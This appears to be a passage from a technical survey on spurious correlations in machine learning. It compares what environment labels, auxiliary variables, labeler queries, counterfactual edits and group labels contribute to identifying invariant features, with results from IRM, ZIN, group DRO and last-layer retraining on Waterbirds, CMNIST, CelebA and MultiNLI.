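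More than two rules fit the training levels. Every level ended at a wall, so "go to the tall wall" would also have earned full reward. Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments to find out which rule the agent had learned, and the results favored "move right" over "move to the wall". Such experiments can help identify the rule an agent learned, but they can't determine whether it was the right one to learn.

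In another of their experiments, the agent was trained to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. They call this a failure only if the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems", because its training is equally consistent with collecting lines and collecting yellow things.

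With perfect correlation, more data of the same kind never helps. Waterbirds would be in this position without its 240 minority images.

### Clean labels with exceptions

With the minority images, and leaving aside any wrong species names, Waterbirds is a case of clean labels with exceptions. The type of bird always matches the label, while the background matches it 95% of the time. It follows that

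$$P(Y \mid \text{bird}, \text{background}) = P(Y \mid \text{bird}),$$

or in words, once the bird is known, the background adds nothing. The reverse isn't true, because two pictures with the same background can have different labels. In John and colleagues' terms, the type of bird is strongly relevant and the background isn't, and this is a fact about frequencies that anyone with enough data (and a way to recognize both features) can confirm. With unlimited data from the same source, a classifier that relies on the background will keep making mistakes, while one that recognizes the bird won't.

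Theorem 1 still applies, but it matters less in practice here. The rival process would choose a background, pick a label that agrees with it 95% of the time, and then add a bird of that type. This would produce the same frequencies, but the background would be a cause of the label and the bird would be an effect of it.

A spurious feature can sometimes match the true label perfectly. Suppose that exposure to a chemical usually causes a disease, and that an infallible blood test detects the disease. A doctor should use the test for diagnosis. But by Lin and colleagues' definition, the exposure is the invariant feature because it causes the disease, and the test result is spurious because it is an effect of the disease. The data show which of the two predicts the disease better, but not which one causes it.

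Exceptions also have to be common enough to affect what training produces. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives a theorem about this for reinforcement learning. Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the wrong goal leads to worse results, and suppose that an agent's total reward in any level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that fails completely in those levels and is perfect everywhere else loses at most α on average. If training can stop at any agent within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere, though the theorem doesn't show that it will. Similarly, the average accuracy of a classifier that uses only the background in Waterbirds is just five percentage points short of perfect.

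One proposal is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable performance. This works only if such levels are available and their rewards are reliable, so someone still has to supply the right answer for the exceptions to the spurious correlation.

A few training examples that break the correlation can help a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved their agent's behavior. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. They gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could be, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

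### Noisy labels

CMNIST is a case of noisy labels. The digit's shape disagrees with the recorded label a quarter of the time, and the color follows the recorded label rather than the shape. So the color carries information about which labels are wrong. For an image whose shape suggests the label 1, the probability that the label is in fact 1 is

$$\frac{0.6375}{0.6375+0.0375} \approx 94\%$$

if the color agrees, and

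$$\frac{0.1125}{0.1125+0.2125} \approx 35\%$$

if it doesn't. The most accurate predictor therefore goes by color whenever the two conflict. It is right 85% of the time, against 75% for a predictor that uses shape alone.

A network that relies on the background in Waterbirds has failed to learn a rule that would do better on its own training distribution. In CMNIST, color gives the best rule for the training distribution, so relying on it isn't a failure of training, and a larger dataset or a better optimizer would only bring the network closer to that rule.

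Noise doesn't always have this effect. If the designers of CMNIST had matched each color to the digit's shape instead of its label, color would add nothing once the shape was known, and the best predictor could ignore it. The effect depends on whether the spurious feature is linked to the errors in the labels. Human annotators could easily create such a link, for example if a water background makes them more likely to mistake a landbird for a waterbird.

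One assumption behind Lin and colleagues' method fails when the invariant features predict the label perfectly. They defend the assumption by arguing that real processes generally include some noise.

### The same result for graphs

A graph here is a set of points joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. When environment labels are missing, methods for classifying graphs often guess them or generate artificial environments. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) showed that neither approach can work in general without further assumptions.

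In the simplest example, each graph has two pieces. The invariant piece disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both environments, while the spurious piece disagrees with it 10% of the time in one environment and 30% in the other. In the pooled data, each piece disagrees with the label 20% of the time, and swapping their roles changes nothing. Any algorithm given only the pooled data must therefore fail either on this dataset or on the one with the roles swapped.

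Generating new environments can make spurious features harder to separate from relevant ones. One technique splits each graph into an invariant and a spurious piece according to the learner's current guess, then combines pieces from different graphs and gives each new graph the label of its supposedly invariant piece. If the learner has confused the two pieces, the new graphs preserve the spurious piece's correlation with the label, while the truly invariant piece predicts the label no better than chance.

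Chen and colleagues propose to exclude the ambiguous cases by assuming that whichever feature has the stronger link to the label in one environment also has the stronger link in the others. They state that this also resolves Lin and colleagues' example, but the assumption isn't enough by itself. X₂ has the stronger link in both environments under process A (80% and 90%, against 75%) and under process B (85%, against 80% and 70%). Both processes therefore satisfy the assumption, and a learner would still need to know whether the stronger feature is invariant or spurious. Their method also uses a second model that has to be sensitive to changes of environment, which is a further assumption about what that model learns.

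### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the label, but ranking features by it does not reliably put the core features first. In Lin and colleagues' example, X₁ provides about 0.19 bits of information about the label and X₂ about 0.39 bits. X₂ therefore ranks first under both processes, which is correct for MCOLOR and wrong for CMNIST.

*FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines such rankings in three datasets with more features. MM-IMDb contains film posters and plot summaries, labeled by genre. CREMA-D and RAVDESS contain recordings of actors expressing emotions, labeled by emotion. The researchers sorted the features into groups, tagged their uses as core or spurious, and ranked the groups by mutual information with the label. Several of the top 20 groups were mostly spurious. In CREMA-D, for instance, surface properties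 of the image were more strongly linked to the emotion label than small facial movements were.

They also compared how well core features alone and spurious features alone separated the labels. On one measure the difference was marginal, and in some cases the spurious features did equally well or better. On another, the core features did consistently but only slightly better. This comparison is weaker evidence than the ranking because it counts features mentioned in machine-generated instructions about the examples instead of measuring the examples themselves.

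The tags in both analyses are annotations, so the results show that mutual information doesn't reproduce the annotators' judgments. If some of those judgments are wrong, they may explain part of the disagreement. The two colored-digit datasets don't have this weakness, because their makers chose the invariant feature.

### Are real data kinder than the theorem?

Theorem 1 shows that every process that fits its assumptions has a rival process, but most of these rivals are absurd, such as one in which forests turn birds into landbirds. One could therefore accept the theorem and still expect a sensible learner to find the right features in most real datasets.

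But people reject the absurd rivals using knowledge from outside the dataset. In place of this knowledge, a learner needs an inductive bias, which is a built-in preference among rules that fit the data equally well. Lin and colleagues think such biases explain why earlier methods succeeded without environment labels. Some of those methods, for example, assume a network trained in the ordinary way will rely mainly on the spurious feature.

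The force of the objection depends on how often the bias suits the data, and the evidence is mixed. In one of Lin and colleagues' artificial datasets, the spurious feature matches the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. When the invariant feature matched the label 90% of the time, EIIL's accuracy in the worst test environment was 16.8%, compared with 57.3% for ERM. When only that match rate was changed, to 80%, EIIL's accuracy was 49.2% and ERM's was 25.8%. On real satellite data, with models trained outside Africa and tested on African land, EIIL's accuracy was 64.8% and ERM's was 58.3%. On real house prices, with models trained on older houses and tested on newer ones, EIIL's average squared error was about twice ERM's.

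In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues count the popular benchmarks CMNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds among the more tractable cases, because their spurious signals are simple and change a lot between environments. But this helps only a learner that knows which environment each example came from. In one of their models, the spurious features equal the label times a coefficient, plus noise, and the coefficient depends on the environment. They prove that if the coefficient is the same in every environment, the invariant features cannot be identified from any amount of data. A learner given unsorted examples is in the same position, because it has no separate environments to compare.

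The objection is most convincing when labels are clean. A photograph labeled "tench" nearly always shows a tench, so a predictor that recognizes the fish gains little from also using the fisherman. The data can in principle show this, but only if they include enough pictures of tench without fishermen and of fishermen with other fish. Some such pictures will turn up by chance, but nobody can deliberately collect more without first suspecting that the fisherman is a spurious feature.

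## What extra information makes identification possible?

In the colored-digit example, the only extra information needed to show which feature was invariant was the environment each image came from. Other information can serve the same purpose, including the time or place of collection, a labeler's answers about new inputs, and texts that people have edited to change their labels. These sources differ in how much of the true labeling function they reveal, and each depends on an assumption about the task.

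### Known environments

Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on pasture, compared with 90% in another. The link between pasture and the label "cow" then varies by country, but a cow has the same shape in both. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) based a training method on this difference in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They also point out that researchers often discard the information the method needs, which is where each example came from. For example, the makers of MNIST, the handwritten digits behind CMNIST, shuffled the work of different writers together, which hides what was stable from one writer to the next.

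Their main example has one cause and one effect of the label:

$$X_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1).$$

N(0, σ²) stands for random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best linear predictor of Y in each environment has these weights:

| Features used | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 |
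|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

The errors in the two training environments favor X₂. Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives an average squared error of 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. Using both features brings the error below 1 in each, and the weights fitted in the first environment give an error of only 0.99 in the second. A method that minimized the average error, or the error in the worst training environment, would therefore rely on X₂. But if somebody set X₂ to a million in a third environment, the predictor that uses both features would be off by about 900,000, while the one that uses X₁ alone would work as before.

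The sign that something is wrong with X₂ is that its best weight changes between environments. This is why invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires a rule that is optimal in every environment, not just accurate in every environment. Let Φ be a function that turns the input into a representation, w a classifier that uses this representation, and Rᵉ the average loss in environment e. The method solves

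$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

The constraint excludes any representation whose best classifier differs between environments. Minimizing the total loss is also necessary, because a representation that discards the whole input can satisfy the constraint.

The loss has to penalize inaccurate probabilities as well as wrong answers. In CMNIST, color usually matches the label in both training environments. If the loss only counted errors, predicting the label that matches the color would be the best use of color in both, and color would appear invariant.

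Solving the problem exactly is difficult, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

Here Φ is the whole predictor and w is a number that multiplies its output. The penalty is zero if changing w slightly from 1 would not reduce the loss in that environment, and λ sets the penalty's weight. On CMNIST, the method did better than ordinary training on the test set but worse in the training environments, where its accuracy was 70.8%, compared with 87.4% for ordinary training.

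Recording environments requires very little access to the labeling function. Nobody has to judge any feature, and with two environments the record is a single bit per example. The method relies on core features having the same relation to the label in every environment. If the radiologists at one hospital call a faint shadow pneumonia and those at another don't, the method will treat the shadow as spurious. It can also miss a spurious feature that is equally reliable in all environments. For instance, if the proportion of women among blond people were the same in every collection of celebrity photographs, and the collections were otherwise alike, comparing them wouldn't expose gender as spurious.

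The number of environments also matters. For linear problems with d input dimensions, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a rule that is invariant across the training environments is invariant in all other environments if there are more than d − r + d/r training environments and they differ enough. Here r is the number of independent directions that the representation keeps. With d = 100 and r = 50, this means more than 52 environments. They call the theorem pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

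Later work found further problems with IRM. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that the practical version can fail when there are too few examples per environment, because the penalty nears zero while the predictor still uses spurious features. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple case in which IRM selects an invariant predictor that does worse in new environments.

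### How different do the environments have to be?

Zhou and colleagues (ICML 2026) use a quantity γ to measure how much the environments differ. In their model, a coefficient links each spurious feature to the label, and γ is the largest difference between two environments in any one feature's coefficient. If a feature has a coefficient of 0.5 in one environment and 0.8 in another, and no other feature's coefficient varies more, then γ is 0.3. A γ of zero is the unidentifiable case from the previous section.

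When the coefficients vary enough, the critical number of examples per environment is

$$n^* = C\,\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

where d is the number of feature dimensions, k the number of invariant ones, |𝓔| the number of environments, and C a constant that depends on the noise and other details. With more than twice this number, some method recovers the invariant part with an error that shrinks as the data grow. With less than half, every method has a large error in at least some cases. Because γ is squared, reducing it from 0.6 to 0.1 multiplies the required examples by 36. A few very different hospitals can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

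This formula applies only when relations are linear and noise is Gaussian. It also requires the environments to vary in every spurious direction, because a large difference in one feature gives no information about the others. For d − k spurious directions, this takes at least d − k + 1 environments.

The experiments on artificial data support the idea that variation helps. With 4 invariant features among 20, the share of selected features that were invariant rose from 20% (what random guessing would give) to 100% when γ was raised from 0.1 to 0.6. But these experiments don't test the formula itself, because they normally used four environments and the theorem would need 17 for 16 spurious directions.

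The Waterbirds results are weaker evidence. IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74% in a "low-diversity" version to 86% in a "high-diversity" one. However, the high-diversity version had no shared link between bird and background, and ordinary training improved more, from 68% to 84%.

Even when the invariant features are identifiable, finding them may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which exactly one direction in the feature space is both predictive and invariant. Exhaustive search finds it from a number of examples polynomial in the problem's size, but takes exponential time. An algorithm that found it in polynomial time would also solve a sparse recovery problem, which means picking out a few relevant coordinates from many.

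This hardness result assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the sparse recovery problem. The assumption is inspired by the planted clique problem, which involves finding a hidden set of mutually connected points in a random network, but Zhou and colleagues say the assumption doesn't follow directly from known results about planted cliques. The hardness result is also about the worst case, so it gives no reason to think that Waterbirds is hard.

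In their construction, finding the predictive direction is harder than removing the spurious feature. They start with the sparse recovery problem and add a single spurious feature, which can be detected from simple covariances because its coefficient differs between environments.

In a separate experiment on artificial data, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method to reach the same accuracy. But exhaustive search is rarely practical because the number of combinations grows so quickly, from 4,845 when choosing 4 features out of 20 to about 41 billion when choosing 4 out of 1,000.

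### Time, place and other auxiliary variables

Datasets often lack environment labels but contain other information about each example, such as when or where somebody collected it. ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose after their impossibility theorem, uses such a variable Z to construct environments. A function ρ divides each example among K environments according to Z. Training then solves

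$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,\{\omega_k\}}\ R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[ R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega,\Phi) - R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k,\Phi) \Big].$$

R is the loss on all the data, and the terms in brackets are the losses in the k-th constructed environment of a shared classifier ω and a classifier ωₖ fitted to that environment alone. If ωₖ does better, the representation Φ contains something unstable and incurs a penalty. The function ρ is chosen to divide the data so that this penalty is as large as possible, while Φ is chosen to keep the total small. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ρ's outputs as weights on a few basic environments.

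The method depends on two conditions. Write H(Y | X) for the uncertainty about the label that remains once X is known. The first condition is that, given the invariant features, no division based on Z provides more information about the label:

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho.$$

The second is that for each spurious feature, some division based on Z does provide more information:

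$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \geq C > 0 \quad \text{for some } \rho.$$

In CMNIST, the environment satisfies both conditions as a choice of Z. Shape is equally reliable in both environments, so knowing the environment doesn't make shape more informative about the label. Knowing the environment does make color slightly more informative, reducing the uncertainty about the label given color from 0.610 bits to 0.595.

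Lin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are sufficient for selecting exactly the invariant features, given a flexible enough classifier, a suitable λ and some further assumptions. They also prove that both conditions are necessary, but only for ZIN's objective, so a different method might succeed without them.

An experiment with artificial locations shows what happens when the second condition fails. Each example has two coordinates, r₁ and r₂, and the strength of the spurious correlation depends only on r₂. With r₂ as Z, accuracy in the worst test environment was 77.2%, close to the 80% that the invariant feature allows. With r₁ as Z, it was 16.8%, about the same as the 16.6% for ordinary training. Although r₁ accurately describes each example, dividing the data by it produces environments in which the spurious correlation is equally strong.

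The first condition fails if Z reveals the label. In the extreme case, one environment contains every example with label 0 and the other every example with label 1. Each specialized classifier can then always give the same answer, so even the invariant features incur a penalty. The same problem arises if an algorithm is allowed to assign each example to an environment individually. Lin and colleagues give EIIL as an instance.

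Real auxiliary variables can fail in less obvious ways. In the satellite task, ZIN's accuracy on African land was 66.1% with latitude and longitude as Z, and 62.5% with climate variables. Lin and colleagues say this is because climate helps predict the type of land cover.

They also trained a network to recognize smiles in CelebA, where gender was the spurious attribute. ZIN, which did not have the gender labels, reached 47.6% accuracy in the worst test environment when given one other annotated attribute and 67.3% when given seven. IRM reached 75.0% using the gender labels. One of the seven attributes was "high cheekbones", which may partly reveal the label because smiling lifts the cheeks, though this evidently didn't ruin the result.

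Using time or place as Z doesn't require asking anyone about the label. But checking the first condition requires knowing which features are invariant, which is what the method is meant to identify. Researchers therefore have to rely on their knowledge of the task. If they assume, for example, that the hour of a photograph has no bearing on whether it shows a cow, they are already making a small claim about the labeling function.

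### Questions to a labeler

A labeler who can answer questions about new inputs gives much more direct access to the true labeling function. Suppose two inputs have different labels and differ in d binary features. Changing those features one at a time, in any order, produces a series of mixtures that leads from the first input to the second, and the label must change somewhere in that series.

We can find such a change by asking for the label of the middle mixture. With two possible labels, it differs from the label at one end, so there is a change in that half of the series. Repeating this on that half halves the number of remaining steps each time, so about log₂ d questions leave only one step. The two inputs on either side of it differ in one feature and have different labels, which makes that feature relevant by the simplest definition. For d = 1,000, ten questions are enough, because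 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Take a picture of a landbird on land and a picture of a waterbird on water that differ in eight features. In order, these are background, light, weather, distance, pose, plumage, feet and bill. Suppose that the labeler goes by the feet:

| Question | Features taken from the waterbird picture | Answer | Where a change must lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Background, light, weather, distance | Landbird | Pose, plumage, feet or bill |
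| 2 | The same, plus pose and plumage | Landbird | Feet or bill |
| 3 | The same, plus feet | Waterbird | Feet |

The answers to three questions identify the feet as a core feature, but they don't establish that the background is spurious. The first answer shows only that changing the background, light, weather and distance together made no difference for this bird. Proving that one of eight binary features never matters would take 128 comparisons, one for each combination of the other seven. With 1,000 features, it would take 2⁹⁹⁹. So a labeler can quickly confirm that a feature is relevant, but without further assumptions about the rule, proving that a feature is irrelevant by asking questions is impractical when there are many features.

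The procedure also requires the labeler to have an answer for every mixture. The third mixture above might be a bird with webbed feet and a songbird's bill. Waterbirds labels birds by species, and no species looks like that, so there may be no right answer. If the labeler can say "unclear", the search still ends at a feature that changes the answer, but the change may be from "landbird" to "unclear". That would show that the feature affects whether the picture has a clear label, not that it distinguishes landbirds from waterbirds.

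Mixing pixels instead of features works even less well. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so 16 questions would narrow the search to one. But most of the mixtures would be collages of two photographs, and the pixel would only mark the point at which the labeler's guess happened to change. One wrong answer can also lead the search to an irrelevant feature, and a labeler who is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, has only a 60% chance of answering all ten questions in a ten-question search correctly.

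### Edited examples

People can avoid impossible mixtures if they make the changes themselves. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping them coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Two workers edited each of 2,500 reviews. The researchers inspected the revisions by hand, rejected about 2%, and randomly kept one acceptable revision for each review that had any.

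A word that editors leave alone appears once in a positive review and once in a negative one. In the original data, "horror" was a sign of a negative review and "romantic" a sign of a positive one. Editors didn't touch these words, so they no longer predicted the label in the combined data. The edits push irrelevant words toward the fifty-fifty split that Gardner and colleagues wanted for every word.

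The table shows accuracy for two language models, a Bi-LSTM trained only on these reviews and BERT, which had already been trained on a large body of text.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original test | Bi-LSTM, revised test | BERT, original test | BERT, revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
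| 3,400 original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The last two rows are the fair comparison because they use the same amount of training data. Training with edited reviews lowered BERT's score by 1.7 points on original reviews and raised it by 9 points on revised ones. Part of that gain is to be expected, since the same workers produced the revised reviews for training and testing. BERT could also distinguish revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so the editing left detectable patterns in the text.

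Results on text from other websites are better evidence. On Amazon reviews, the Bi-LSTM reached 82.7% accuracy and BERT 85.1% when trained on the mixed set, compared with 65.9% and 80.0% when trained on the same number of original reviews. BERT also improved by about four points on both Twitter posts and Yelp reviews. A third network did slightly worse on Amazon reviews with the mixed set.

Kaushik and colleagues repeated the procedure with sentence pairs from SNLI. Workers rewrote either the first or the second sentence to fit a new label. After training on the full original dataset, a network that saw only the second sentence had 69.0% accuracy, even though the label is supposed to depend on how the two sentences relate. When it trained only on revised pairs, its accuracy fell to 32.4%, slightly below the 34.7% for always choosing the most common label.

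An edit gives more information about the labeling function than a label does, because it shows a set of changes that is enough to reverse a particular text's label. Edits cost more as a result. The workers received $0.65 per revision, which works out to $7.80 an hour, based on pilot tests in which revising a review took about five minutes. The whole study cost $10,778.14.

However, an unedited word may still be relevant. If a review contains ten expressions of praise, a worker who adds a sarcastic opening and changes the rating may leave several of them alone. When two workers edited the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average. The overlap was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words or punctuation marks and 16.2% for the longest ones. Apparently, many different small edits can reverse the sentiment of a long review.

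*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) examines how incomplete edits affect a classifier. In its model, an ideal edit changes all the relevant features and none of the spurious ones. If workers rely on a few simple patterns, some relevant features stay unchanged and appear with both labels, as "horror" and "romantic" do. The classifier may then learn to ignore those relevant features.

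Larger edits are one possible remedy. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write looser variations of the original reviews, and in some settings these worked better as training data than the human edits. This method relies on the language model's learned distinction between positive and negative text instead of the workers' judgment.

### Variables that nobody recorded

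When a correlation changes because of something outside the text, editing the text can't reveal the cause. Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, asked crowd workers to describe such unmeasured variables in ordinary language. For a photograph of a tench, for example, a worker might note that the photographer was probably on a fishing trip.

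The method assumes that the distribution of the annotated variable c may change in future data, while the relation between the label and the pair (x, c) stays the same. Training then aims for good performance under many possible distributions of c, not just the one in the training data. The researchers report that the results were often close to those of a model that had the true values of c.

In this approach, workers say what might vary rather than which features determine the label, but they still have to think of the right variable. If nobody mentions fishing trips, training will not specifically prepare the model for photographs taken underwater.

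Lin and colleagues list such annotations as a possible choice of Z for their method, ZIN. But the workers know each example's label when they write their notes, so the notes may violate ZIN's first condition. For example, a worker who knows that a review is negative may write that the reviewer left the cinema angry. Dividing the reviews by such notes would partly divide them by label, which could make even the core features look unstable.

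## What do group labels provide, and how many are needed?

Most methods for handling spurious features use group labels, which are more systematic than crowd workers' notes. Somebody names one attribute they suspect is spurious, such as the background, and an annotator records its value for each image.

Whoever chose background as the attribute to label had already decided that it shouldn't affect the answer, so the annotator only records which background is present.

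### The same groups for opposite tasks

Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the Waterbirds task so that the network had to identify the background instead of the bird. This swapped the core and spurious features without changing any group labels. The four groups contained the same pictures as before, and the same two groups were in the minority.

The colored digits are an even clearer case, because CMNIST and MCOLOR have the same distribution of images and labels. Suppose that someone records each image's color, forms four groups from label and color, and looks for the rule with the best worst-group accuracy. A rule that follows the digit's shape is right 75% of the time in every group. A rule that follows color is always right in two groups and always wrong in the other two. Recording shape instead of color reverses the result:

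| Attribute recorded | Worst-group accuracy of the shape rule | Worst-group accuracy of the color rule |
|---|---|---|
| Color | 75% | 0% |
| Shape | 0% | 85% |

So group labels do get around Lin and colleagues' impossibility theorem, but the answer comes from the person who decided which attribute to record.

The person who chooses which attribute to record can choose badly. If the attribute were webbed feet, the group "landbirds with webbed feet" would consist mostly of mislabeled pictures and annotators' mistakes. A method that concentrates on the worst group would then give those pictures the most weight, and no one could detect the problem from the group labels alone.

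### Training on the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, is the best-known way to use group labels in training. Sagawa and colleagues applied it to large neural networks in the paper that introduced Waterbirds. Instead of the average loss over all examples, it minimizes the average loss in whichever group has the highest:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \ \max_g \ \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

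Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g. The 56 waterbirds on land can therefore determine the whole objective.

The worst group can change during training, so the algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group, and the weights add up to 1. Each step draws an example (x, y) from some group g and makes two updates:

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta_q\, \ell(f_\theta(x),\, y)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big).$$

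The first update raises the group's weight if the loss is high, and the algorithm then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The second changes the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss, by an amount proportional to the group's weight. The two values of η are step sizes. For example, if four groups start with weights of 0.25 and a waterbird on land has a loss of 2, a step size of 0.1 raises that group's weight to about 0.29. Only training uses the group labels, so new pictures don't need them.

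Group DRO did little for networks that fit their training data perfectly. Such a network has almost no loss in any group, so the worst group's loss is also close to zero and there is nothing left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues had to stop the network from fitting every example, either by penalizing large parameters much more strongly than usual or by ending training early. The table gives worst-group test accuracy:

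| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The penalty and early stopping made ERM worse, because a network that can't fit everything gives up the rare groups first.

Small groups also have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, the addition is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

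### Reweighting and subsampling

A simpler method gives each example a fixed weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. On Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. In Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, this raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

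Fixed weights can fail because a group's size doesn't determine how hard it is to learn. Sagawa and colleagues also show that sometimes no fixed weights work. In their example, with two data points and a non-convex loss, group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting results in 1.

Subsampling reduces every group to the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, it keeps 224 of the 4,795 training pictures. Even so, Kirichenko and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy as 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA.

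Group DRO, reweighting and subsampling all require a group label for every training example, which means 162,770 labels for CelebA and 206,175 for MultiNLI.

### What a network learns despite the background

Kirichenko and colleagues found a way to use far fewer labels by studying how ordinary networks fail. They trained networks with ERM on versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 95% or 100% of the pictures followed the usual link between bird and background. They tested each network on ordinary pictures and on pictures with the background replaced by plain gray. For the reversed task, they removed the bird and kept the background.

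| Pictures that follow the link | Naming the bird: ordinary pictures | Naming the bird: background removed | Naming the background: ordinary pictures | Naming the background: bird removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% | 77.4% | 93.1% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% | 36.1% | 92.7% |

As the link between bird and background got stronger, worst-group accuracy fell from 91.9% to 38.4% on ordinary pictures but stayed near 94% on pictures with the backgrounds removed. So the networks could recognize the birds well even when every training picture followed the link, but the background overrode the bird when the two conflicted. The networks' output scores fit this explanation, since the score for a whole picture was roughly the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone.

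The networks had already trained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of birds, with labels that people had checked. Their ability to recognize birds therefore need not have come from Waterbirds. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds from scratch, its worst-group accuracy was 6.9%.

### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of an image classifier takes a list of numbers that the earlier layers have computed, here 2,048 per picture, and combines them into a score for each label. If the earlier layers already represent both the bird and the background, it may be enough to change how the last layer weighs them. Kirichenko and colleagues do this in four steps:

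1. Train the whole network with ERM, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and compute the 2,048 numbers for each picture in a separate set with group labels.
3. Keep all the pictures in the smallest group of that set, and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
4. Fit a new last layer to this balanced set, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times and average the weights.

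The penalty is important on Waterbirds because the balanced set has only about 500 pictures, each described by 2,048 numbers. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

The labeled pictures come from the validation set, the part of the data researchers normally set aside for choosing training settings. The table compares worst-group accuracy for the main methods. The reweighting figures come from Sagawa and colleagues, and the rest come from Kirichenko and colleagues.

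| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Reweighting | Training and validation | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Subsampling | Training and validation | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation only | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

Fitting the last layer to new pictures also helps. When Kirichenko and colleagues reused training pictures instead, accuracy on CelebA fell to 80.7%. When they removed the blond men from the first stage and used them only for the last layer, it rose to 89.0%. Their explanation is that a network represents pictures it has trained on differently from pictures it hasn't seen, so a last layer fitted to the training pictures works less well on new ones.

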